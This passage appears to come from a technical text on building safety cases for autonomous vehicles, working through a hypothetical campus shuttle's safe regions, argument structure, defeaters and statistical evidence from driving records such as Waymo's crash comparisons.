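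The permitted rate of departures from the safe region must also be consistent with the main claim. The shuttle covers 25,000 km in about 2,000 hours a year, an average of 12.5 km/h, so it takes 800,000 hours to cover 10 million km. At the permitted rate, it would leave the region eight times in those hours. Suppose the developer allots a quarter of the limit on pedestrian injuries to this hazard and keeps the rest for others, such as failing to brake for someone crossing. The eight departures must then cause no more than a quarter of a serious injury on average, so no more than one departure in 32 may seriously injure a pedestrian. The safety case needs evidence for that fraction. If the footway is packed whenever lectures end, one in 32 may be too optimistic, and the developer will have to tighten the requirement.

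The requirement allows the policy to leave the safe region at most once in 100,000 hours, which is once in 720 million decisions at 7,200 decisions an hour. One shuttle would need 50 years to complete that many hours.

Safe regions for other machines are often limits on distance too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which researchers took limits on the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker from standards for collaborative robots. Software checked whether the distance stayed within those limits while the robot worked.

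### Assumptions about other road users

A kerb stays where it is, but a vehicle in front can brake. The region for following another vehicle therefore depends on what the designer assumes the other driver might do. The best-known treatment is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They wanted a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and they turn that rule into a minimum distance:

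*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*₆² / 2*B*

with these terms:

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the two vehicles. If the formula gives a negative number, the gap is zero.
- *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear vehicle and *v*₆ the speed of the one in front.
- *ρ* is the response time, before the rear vehicle starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear vehicle may accelerate during the response time.
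- *b* is the least braking the rear vehicle will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking the rear vehicle assumes of the one in front.

If two vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The rear vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, covering 10.25 m and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 m to stop, for a total of about 65.4 m. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, about 40.4 m.

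Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle following this rule never hits the one in front while the assumptions hold. If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear vehicle must brake at a rate of at least *b* once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is long enough for it to do this without a collision, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule and a version for vehicles driving towards each other, in which both must brake.

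If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance grows to 45.4 m. A vehicle that kept only 40.4 m would hit the stationary leader at about 23 km/h. The most cautious assumption, that the leader can stop instantly, requires 65.4 m, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this conflict between caution and usefulness, and want regulators to set the assumed values.

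Agreed values would help settle who was to blame for a crash, but the shuttle's main claim counts every serious injury in a crash involving the shuttle, whoever caused it. Its safety case would therefore have to estimate how often other people break the assumptions, and also cover what the scenario leaves out. For example, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, restricts the single-lane case to two vehicles and adds a "no comet" assumption.

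In April 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions a developer has to consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) raises the question of whether a vehicle should assume that someone could jump sideways into the road at any moment. If the shuttle assumed that of everyone on the footway, it could hardly move when people were nearby.

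Developers still have to find values that suit their own roads. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), offers methods for finding these values, updating them as a situation unfolds, and validating them. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the group that wrote IEEE 2846, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could therefore use IEEE 2846 to help defend an assumption about how the vehicle ahead brakes, but not one about the shuttle's camera.

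### How a region goes wrong

A formula can be exact and still describe the wrong set of states. For example, the shuttle's width of 2.1 m includes only its body. Suppose its mirrors stick out another 20 cm. At an offset of 0.5 m, the shuttle is inside its region, but one mirror is 15 cm over the footway at head height. A proof that the shuttle stays in the region would not protect a pedestrian from the mirror, because nobody listed it as a hazard.

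Unlisted hazards often come from uses that the designers didn't anticipate. The *STPA Handbook* describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars on moving ferries, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks cleared the decks. Hawkins and colleagues recommend looking for missing scenarios through simulation, review by people with varied experience, and comparison of the list with data from systems in operation. Claims of complete coverage deserve suspicion because a count can include only known hazards. Arab and colleagues report that their method covers 100% of hazards, but they concede that some hazardous states may be unknown.

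Another kind of error arises when the sensors can't exactly measure the state in the formula. The shuttle's safe region is defined by its true offset, but the policy receives only a measured one. If the camera is never wrong by more than 0.1 m, keeping the measured offset within 0.4 m keeps the true offset within 0.5 m. Without a limit on the camera's error, no threshold on the measured offset can guarantee that the true offset stays in the region.

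An Airbus A320 ran into this problem when it landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Braking systems that are dangerous in flight must work only on the ground, and the designers had defined "on the ground" through measurements: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots. The aircraft touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. According to Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes were unavailable for 4 seconds and the reverse thrust for 9. Two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries. The software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

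Making every region smaller to cover such cases can create new hazards. Allowing for the mirrors would cut the shuttle's limit from 0.5 m to 0.3 m. Suppose the shuttle exceeds 0.3 m once every 100 hours, and a runtime monitor, which checks the limit during operation, stops it each time. The shuttle would then make 20 emergency stops a year, some of them just past a blind bend with a delivery van behind. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar warning about a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there and is hit from behind.

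Folding mirrors would be a better remedy here than a smaller region. Where a smaller region is unavoidable, the system need not stop immediately when it leaves that region. In one SACE example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors carries its passengers to a safe place at low speed. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines that retraces its path and lands safely if it loses its signal.

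Regions can also conflict. Suppose a cyclist comes the other way, close to the edge of the shuttle's lane, and the developer requires a gap of 1 m. Offsets are measured from the centre of the lane and are positive away from the footway. The cyclist's elbow is 1.7 m from the centre of the lane and the shuttle's side is 1.05 m from its middle, so the shuttle's offset must be −0.35 m or less. To keep the shuttle off the footway, the offset must be −0.5 m or more. That leaves a strip 15 cm wide, which is too narrow for a shuttle whose camera can be wrong by 10 cm in either direction. If the cyclist swerves 20 cm closer, no offset meets both requirements.

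Including speed in the formula can help. If the developer can justify a gap of 0.5 m at walking pace, offsets from −0.5 m to −0.05 m become acceptable even after the swerve, provided the shuttle has slowed down in time. RSS avoids some conflicts similarly. Each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on how much the car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not work if a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, because it might have to brake and accelerate at once.

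Sometimes the best action is to leave the region. Arab and colleagues simulated emergencies at a T-junction, varying the speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road over 1,880 runs. Evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions, and the average impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. The simulations covered only one layout, but their results count against an absolute rule to stay in the lane. RSS itself requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Before the shuttle could be allowed to swerve beside the footway, its developer would first have to show that it can reliably detect anyone standing where it would swerve.

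## Building the argument from claim to evidence

The hazard analysis gives the shuttle's developer a list of dangerous states and, for one of them, a safe region. In the argument, the developer has to explain why controlling those hazards would make the main claim true and give evidence that they are under control.

### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Many safety case writers borrow from Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who studied in the 1950s how people argue outside mathematics. In one of Toulmin's examples, Peterson is a Swede and scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin divides an argument like this into six parts:

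- The claim is that Peterson is not a Roman Catholic.
- The grounds are the facts about the case, here that Peterson is a Swede.
- The warrant is the rule that leads from the grounds to the claim: scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics.
- The backing supports the warrant, for example with church membership figures.
- The qualifier, "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim.
- A rebuttal is an exception that would undo the argument, such as Peterson having Polish parents.

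Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence on safety cases. In ordinary logic, a reader can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter because he wanted to cover fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Engineers who disagree about a system usually disagree about facts, and Rushby sees no need to change the logic for that. Hawkins accepts Toulmin's components of an argument and blames weak safety cases on how people write them.

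### Two notations

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both notations show the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and most of their elements correspond to Toulmin's:

| Role in the argument | Toulmin | GSN | CAE |
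|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer asserts | Claim | Goal | Claim |
| The facts it rests on | Grounds | Solution | Evidence |
| The reasoning between them | Warrant | Strategy | Argument |
| Why that reasoning holds | Backing | Justification | Side-claim |
| Something taken as true | None | Assumption | Claim without support |
| What the terms refer to | None | Context | Text attached to the claim |
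| How strong the claim is | Qualifier | None | None |
| A reason to doubt it | Rebuttal | Challenge | Defeater |

GSN lets a writer connect a goal directly to its subgoals and leave out the strategy when it seems obvious. Rushby objects that two readers may then imagine different strategies. CAE expects the writer to put an argument, often a lengthy one, between a claim and its subclaims.

GSN's context element has also caused confusion. Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, found three ways of reading it. Suppose the context for "the shuttle is acceptably safe" is a design document. The writer may mean it only as a definition of "the shuttle", but a reviewer could read it as a claim that the vehicles in the depot match the document and think somebody has checked them. Graydon recommends treating every context as a definition, so that a claim about the real vehicles has to appear separately,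 with its own evidence.

### The shuttle's argument in outline

The top of the shuttle's argument fits in an indented outline, so a diagram isn't essential. The figures are invented, as before, and the percentages are shares of the limit of one serious injury per 10 million km.

- Main claim: serious injuries involving shuttle model A with software 4.2 stay below one per 10 million km for each of passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.
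  - Context: two years on the campus loop within the ODD, and while the shuttle is stopping after a condition fails.
  - Strategy: take each hazard in turn and give it a share of each group's limit.
    - Claim 1: injuries from leaving the lane stay within 10% for passengers, 25% for pedestrians and 20% for cyclists. (Undeveloped)
    - Claim 2: injuries from failing to stop for someone or something ahead stay within 20%, 50% and 25%.
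    - Claim 3: injuries from passing a bicycle too closely stay within 35% for cyclists.
    - Claim 4: injuries from braking or turning too sharply stay within 40% for passengers.
    - Claim 5: injuries from moving off while someone is boarding stay within 10% for passengers and 10% for pedestrians.
      - Claim 5.1: the motor has no power while a door is open. Evidence: wiring inspection and 2,000 test starts.
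      - Claim 5.2: a closing door reopens when it touches someone. Evidence: the door maker's tests.
    - Side-claim A: these five hazards account for every serious injury that the main claim counts.
    - Side-claim B: no group's shares add up to more than 100%.

Side-claim B is easy to check, since the shares come to 80% for passengers, 85% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists. Claim 1 stays undeveloped for now because its support will include a proof about the steering policy. In a GSN diagram, a small diamond under the goal would mark it as undeveloped.

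### Ways to split a claim

The developer could have divided the main claim differently. Every way of splitting a claim needs a side-claim to justify putting the pieces back together:

| Split by | Pieces for the shuttle | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Leaving the lane, failing to stop | The hazard list is complete, including combinations of hazards |
| Component | Camera, policy, steering, brakes | Parts that are safe separately are also safe together |
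| Life-cycle stage | Testing, service, software update | No stage is missing, and nothing relevant changes unnoticed between stages |
| ODD | Dry road, wet road | The conditions cover the whole ODD, including changes from one to another |

The side-claim for components often fails. In Rushby's example, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Some properties, such as timing, do add up. If the shuttle's camera needs 0.2 seconds, its policy 0.1 and its steering 0.15, together they take 0.45 seconds, which fits into the half-second cycle if passing data between them takes less than 0.05 seconds.

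Splitting a claim by stage or by operational design domain (ODD) can leave gaps at the boundaries. For example, a technician may replace the camera overnight, after the tests and before the next day's service, and mount it two degrees off. The Airbus that landed at Warsaw on one side first was briefly in a state between the "in the air" and "on the ground" states its designers had planned for.

Writers often combine several ways of dividing up the argument. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues divide a vehicle into components first and then consider properties such as timing and reliability. Splitting by property first would be awkward because some properties, including safety, belong to the whole vehicle.

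Published examples often neglect the side-claims. Bloomfield and colleagues say they leave many out of their own examples to save space, and that a real case would have to justify them. An example from the GSN Community Standard, which Rushby reproduces, lists "All hazards have been identified" as an assumption. That statement is the one most likely to be false, and a writer who copies the example will assume it without justification.

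### Deductive steps and leftover doubt

A safety case as a whole is inductive, but single steps in it can be deductive, meaning that the claims below guarantee the claim above. Claims 1 to 5 alone give only inductive support to the shuttle's main claim, because an unlisted hazard could still injure people. Adding both side-claims makes the step deductive. If every serious injury comes from one of the five hazards, each hazard stays within its shares, and no group's shares add up to more than 100%, then no group's total can exceed its limit.

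In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend making every step "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They expect early drafts to have gaps, and suggest adding an unsupported side-claim, "something missing here", to an inductive step so that nobody forgets the gap.

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, so writing down side-claim A does not make the shuttle's main claim any more certain. It does let a reviewer see exactly what to challenge, and the developer must then find evidence for it.

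Bloomfield and Rushby also limit the kinds of step a writer can use to five "blocks", all of which the shuttle's case needs:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the outline does by hazard.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "the shuttle is safe" became a limit on serious injuries.
- Substitution carries a claim over from one thing to another that is equivalent for the purpose, such as from a model to the real shuttle.
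- Calculation derives a claim from others by arithmetic or proof.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the facts that support it directly.

Each block has its own conditions. For substitution, the writer must show that the two things really are equivalent in the ways that matter.

Doubt that has moved down to the evidence still has to be addressed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose all six members of the hazard team sign a statement that their list is complete. They would probably sign whether or not they had missed something, so the signatures are weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if a separate team makes its own list and finds nothing new, because that team could well have noticed a missing hazard.

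Assurance 2.0 doesn't demand certainty. Developers must search for doubts, deal with those they find and consciously accept the ones that remain.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step of the argument or an item of evidence. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, uses the term rebutting defeater for a reason why a claim can't be true. A film of the shuttle pulling away with a door open would rebut claim 5.1. An undermining defeater is a reason why evidence may be wrong, for example that the test starts used a different door switch. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. The reasoning may be flawed even if the evidence is sound and the claim is true.

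Eliminative argumentation builds the whole safety case by listing reasons why the main claim could be false and refuting them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed the idea at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their paper *Eliminative Induction* proposes judging confidence by the doubts a writer has eliminated. Assurance 2.0, by contrast, keeps the positive argument and attaches such doubts to it as defeaters.

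Starting from doubts makes it harder for writers to collect only favourable evidence. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for vehicles and other machines, adopted eliminative induction for a certification in 2018 after using GSN in six earlier cases. The company reports that the new approach seems to make a case "more honest", although that is its opinion of its own work. The method doesn't ensure completeness, since writers can't eliminate doubts they haven't thought of. Counting resolved defeaters doesn't help much either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the count doesn't define how much confidence each one adds.

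### One defeater from start to finish

An engineer from the university's bus depot reads the shuttle's outline and points out that a driver could run into the back of the shuttle while it is standing still. The main claim covers serious injuries from such a crash, so it could be false even if all five hazard claims were true. This objection is an undercutting defeater for the step by hazard, specifically a reason to reject side-claim A.

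Assurance 2.0, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes it, requires the team to refute the defeater or sustain it. Sustaining it means accepting that it is right and changing the argument or the system. Until the team does either, side-claim A and every claim above it, including the main claim, count as unsupported.

The developer first tries to refute the defeater by arguing that campus traffic is too slow to injure anyone seriously. The depot's records show that drivers hit the back of the old minibus twice in ten years, without serious injury. The minibus covered 250,000 km in that time, so the rate was 80 such collisions per 10 million km. The developer has 20% of the passengers' limit in reserve, which is 0.2 of a serious injury per 10 million km. If drivers hit the shuttle as often as they hit the minibus, the reserve allows at most one serious passenger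 injury for every 400 collisions. Two collisions without serious injury can't establish a rate that low, so the team sustains the defeater.

Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, argue for more confidence in a particular element, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor the system in service for problems. The team has already tried a rebuttal and now uses the other four.

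It changes the argument by adding Claim 6, that passenger injuries from rear collisions stay within the remaining 20%. It also removes the shuttle's standing room. Crash records from elsewhere suggest one serious injury per 1,000 slow rear collisions when passengers are seated (another invented figure). At 80 collisions per 10 million km, that gives 0.08 serious injuries, well under the 0.2 that Claim 6 allows. The operator commits to carrying no standing passengers and to reporting every rear collision. Two rear collisions in the first two years would mean reassessing Claim 6.

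Adding Claim 6 doesn't repair side-claim A. The hazard team has learned that its method can miss a hazard, so it should now have less confidence in the rest of its list. The team had only asked what the shuttle might do wrong. When it goes through the list again, asking what other people might do to the shuttle, it identifies the hazard of a skateboarder holding on to the back. The hazard log in Hawkins's worked example of an insulin pump similarly leaves out allergic reactions to the pump's materials. Hawkins adds that hazard and also asks for an argument that the search for hazards was rigorous and for a way to report new ones.

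The team should keep a record of all this. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers document defeaters inconsistently and often poorly. They propose a card that records who raised the defeater, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team resolved it. For the rear collision, the record should include the failed rebuttal, or a new engineer might later suggest that campus traffic is too slow to matter and restore the standing room. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies, so it isn't yet clear whether busy teams would keep them up to date.

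Bloomfield and Rushby suggest seeking out objections by having a separate team write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. The team's task is easier than the developer's because it needs only one strong defeater.

### Writing the argument in logic

If the steps of an argument are deductive, the developer can write them in a formal logic and let a program check them. In the simplest version, each step becomes a rule. With *C*₁ to *C*₆ for the hazard claims, *A* and *B* for the side-claims and *M* for the main claim, the top step of the revised case is

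*C*₁ AND *C*₂ AND … AND *C*₆ AND *A* AND *B* IMPLIES *M*

The program checks that such rules connect the main claim to the evidence without gaps or circles, but it takes each rule on trust. A fuller version also writes out what the claims mean. If *r*₁ to *r*₆ are the rates of passenger injury from the six hazards and *L* is the limit, the program can prove from the claims that

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₆ ≤ (0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2)*L* = *L*

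The main claim, however, is that the rate is below the limit. The equality sign shows that adding Claim 6 has used up the whole reserve, so the rate could equal the limit. A human reader could easily miss this problem. To fix it, the developer has to reduce one of the shares slightly.

Programs can also find contradictions between parts of a large case that different people wrote. The engineer responsible for camera faults may assume that the shuttle stops immediately wherever it is, while a colleague working on rear collisions assumes that it never stops just past a blind bend. Each branch makes sense on its own, but together they are inconsistent, and in ordinary logic anything follows from inconsistent premises, including the main claim. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies a reasoning engine called s(CASP) to Assurance 2.0 cases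 for this sort of analysis.

However, a program can't check whether the premises are true. Rushby gives the example of a logically valid argument that Spiderman is mortal because all men are mortal and Spiderman is a man. A program would also have accepted the shuttle's original argument with five hazards, because side-claim A was that the list was complete. Seeing that the list was incomplete required knowledge of buses.

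Graydon objects that nobody has shown that formalised arguments bring a benefit. Translating a case into logic takes skilled work, and the bus engineer might not have been able to read the result.

Rushby's reply starts with the point that people reason badly without help. Many university students accept the argument that all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. It is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Reviewers of published safety cases have also missed errors that other reviewers caught. A program finds every error of logic in the argument it is given, so reviewers could concentrate on the premises. Rushby doesn't want programs to write the argument, because people need to think it through themselves.

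Part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Rushby concedes that the fallacies in those published cases weren't strictly errors of logic. Their writers had not framed the arguments deductively. The cases therefore show that human review is unreliable, but not that a theorem prover would have found the same mistakes. A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same case with the same planted errors, in plain language for one group and with a checked formal version for the other. Until someone reports such a result, Graydon's objection stands for whole arguments. It is easier to justify formalising only the parts with a lot of arithmetic or many shared assumptions, and keeping a plain version for everyone else.

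### Patterns and their risks

Safety case writers reuse whole arguments as well as individual steps. A pattern is an argument with blanks to fill in, such as "{system} is acceptably safe because the developer has dealt with each of {hazards}". The best-known patterns for learned components come from York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021. It has a pattern for each of six stages: setting the component's scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. SACE, York's method for the hazards of autonomy, does the same for the system around the component. For the shuttle, AMLAS would cover the steering network, and SACE would cover how the shuttle behaves around the loop's pedestrians and in its weather when that network is steering.

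New kinds of system need new patterns. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and spoken or written instructions and produces driving actions. A passenger could tell such a vehicle to reverse while someone is walking behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer one pattern for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. To fill in these patterns, they extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen after a harmless instruction.

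The patterns should be used together, because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection claim. In the case study, Yu and colleagues say that accepting safe instructions avoids too many penalty points in the simulator. A better reason on a real road is that a passenger may be asking the vehicle to pull over because someone is ill.

Yu and colleagues split their claims by nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. The argument must therefore also claim that these situations cover every instruction that matters, but a passenger could ask for something outside them, such as opening the doors. They leave ambiguous and malicious instructions for future work. Their case study, on a driving model called SimLingo that runs in the CARLA simulator, shows that an engineer can fill in the argument patterns, but not that doing so uncovers dangers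 that would otherwise be missed.

Writers can end up filling in a pattern's blanks instead of thinking. Yu and colleagues' algorithm looks for evidence to support every claim at the bottom of the case, but has no explicit step to look for evidence against those claims. Rushby adds that it is harder to state when a whole pattern applies than when a single block does. Some researchers therefore attach critical questions to each pattern for the writer to answer before using it.

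Suppose a pattern requires the shuttle's developer to claim that the training data are complete. The developer writes "data set 3 is complete" and cites a report on its 40,000 images. This completes the pattern, but nobody has asked whether any of those images show low sun on a wet road. A reviewer can check for this problem by replacing "shuttle" with "delivery robot" throughout the argument. If it still sounds convincing, the developer has probably copied the pattern without adding anything about the shuttle.

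## What testing, simulation and driving records can show

The claims at the bottom of the shuttle's argument need evidence, and the most obvious kind is a long record of driving without harm. Claim 1, on leaving the lane, rests on the requirement that the shuttle leave its safe region at most once in 100,000 operating hours. Suppose the developer runs the shuttle for 10,000 hours and it never leaves the region. A shuttle that leaves the region every 20,000 hours on average, five times the allowed rate, could produce the same record by chance.

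### The rule of three

Statisticians deal with this by asking how high the rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the chance of a departure in any one hour is *p*, the chance of none in *n* hours is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻ᵖⁿ

The approximation is very close when *p* is small. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5%. Setting *e*⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

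*p* = ln(20) / *n* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If no events occur in *n* hours, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 hours without a departure, the limit is one departure in about 3,300 hours, which is 30 times the permitted rate of one in 100,000. To bring the limit down to the permitted rate, the developer needs 300,000 hours without a departure, which would take one shuttle 150 years at 2,000 hours a year.

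In practice it would probably take longer, because a single departure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, and even a shuttle that meets the permitted rate can have one. A shuttle whose true rate is half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a departure. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, a shuttle would have about a one in four chance of at least one departure in that time.

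The rule holds only if the rate is constant and each departure is independent of the others. Suppose departures come in groups of five, on afternoons when low sun falls on a wet road. A clean record then limits the rate of such afternoons to 3/*n*, and so the rate of departures to 15/*n*. The test hours must also resemble the hours of service, so a summer of testing doesn't count towards November. The shuttle, including its software, must stay the same throughout.

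### From 275 million miles to 271 million

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, this was a strong reason to think that test driving alone could not establish safety.

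Waymo has now driven almost that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles and two to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category, because it judges its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The American death rate also includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

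Researchers cannot calculate crash rates per mile for Waymo's competitors, because American companies must report crashes but not how far they drive. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This can show that junction crashes make up a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes, but that share could be small because the fleet has many crashes elsewhere.

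### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police.

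Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

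According to Waymo, its cars have 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human rate includes a correction for unreported crashes, which is the least certain part of the comparison. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for the method. They analysed 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase, although a real increase in the rarer types could be too small to detect.

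In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the comparison independently. They read the written account of each driverless crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Allowing only for counting error, the true reduction is between about 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgement adds more uncertainty, but the advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly excluded another 139 crashes. For injury crashes they found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

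Both analyses use Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so they are not fully independent. Their results differ more for individual cities. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small, and only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS's city figures include crashes without injuries, which may explain part of the San Francisco gap. Waymo's weighting of districts may also contribute.

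Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and lacks automatic emergency braking, so the comparison may mainly show the benefit of better braking technology. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this objection. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million Waymo miles and found that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference in claims. But the drivers of recent cars include tired and distracted ones, so having fewer claims than they do doesn't show that Waymo meets the UN standard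 of a competent and careful driver.

### Serious injuries and deaths

There is less evidence about crashes with more severe injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% is a large improvement. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time, so data for the most recent months may be incomplete.

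For single cities the numbers soon run out. Waymo lists a reduction of 100% in three of them, because no such crash occurred there. The rule of three shows how much those zeros are worth:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper limit on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The rates are crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. The limit is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, so a fleet somewhat worse than human drivers could easily have the same clean record there.

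This company's records settle the question for injuries in general and, across all its cities together, for serious injuries, but not for deaths. They would also be long enough to support a claim like the shuttle's, since three crashes in 437 million km give an upper limit of about one in 56 million km for all groups of people together, well below one in 10 million. But the shuttle's developer can't use that record, because the shuttle has different sensors, software and brakes.

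### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three does not use what the developer knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability assigned to each possible rate before the test. But nobody can justify a complete curve of these probabilities, and a conveniently chosen curve can produce almost any answer.

Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues at City, University of London, helped to develop conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the system's developer to state and defend only one belief. The calculation then uses the worst case consistent with that belief.

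Suppose the shuttle's developer can justify being 80% confident that the departure rate is no more than one in a million hours. In the worst case, that 80% sits exactly at one in a million, and the remaining 20% sits just above the permitted one in 100,000, where a bad shuttle is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* hours without a departure, the confidence that the shuttle meets the requirement is at least

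0.8*e*⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ / (0.8*e*⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.2*e*⁻ⁿᐟ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰)

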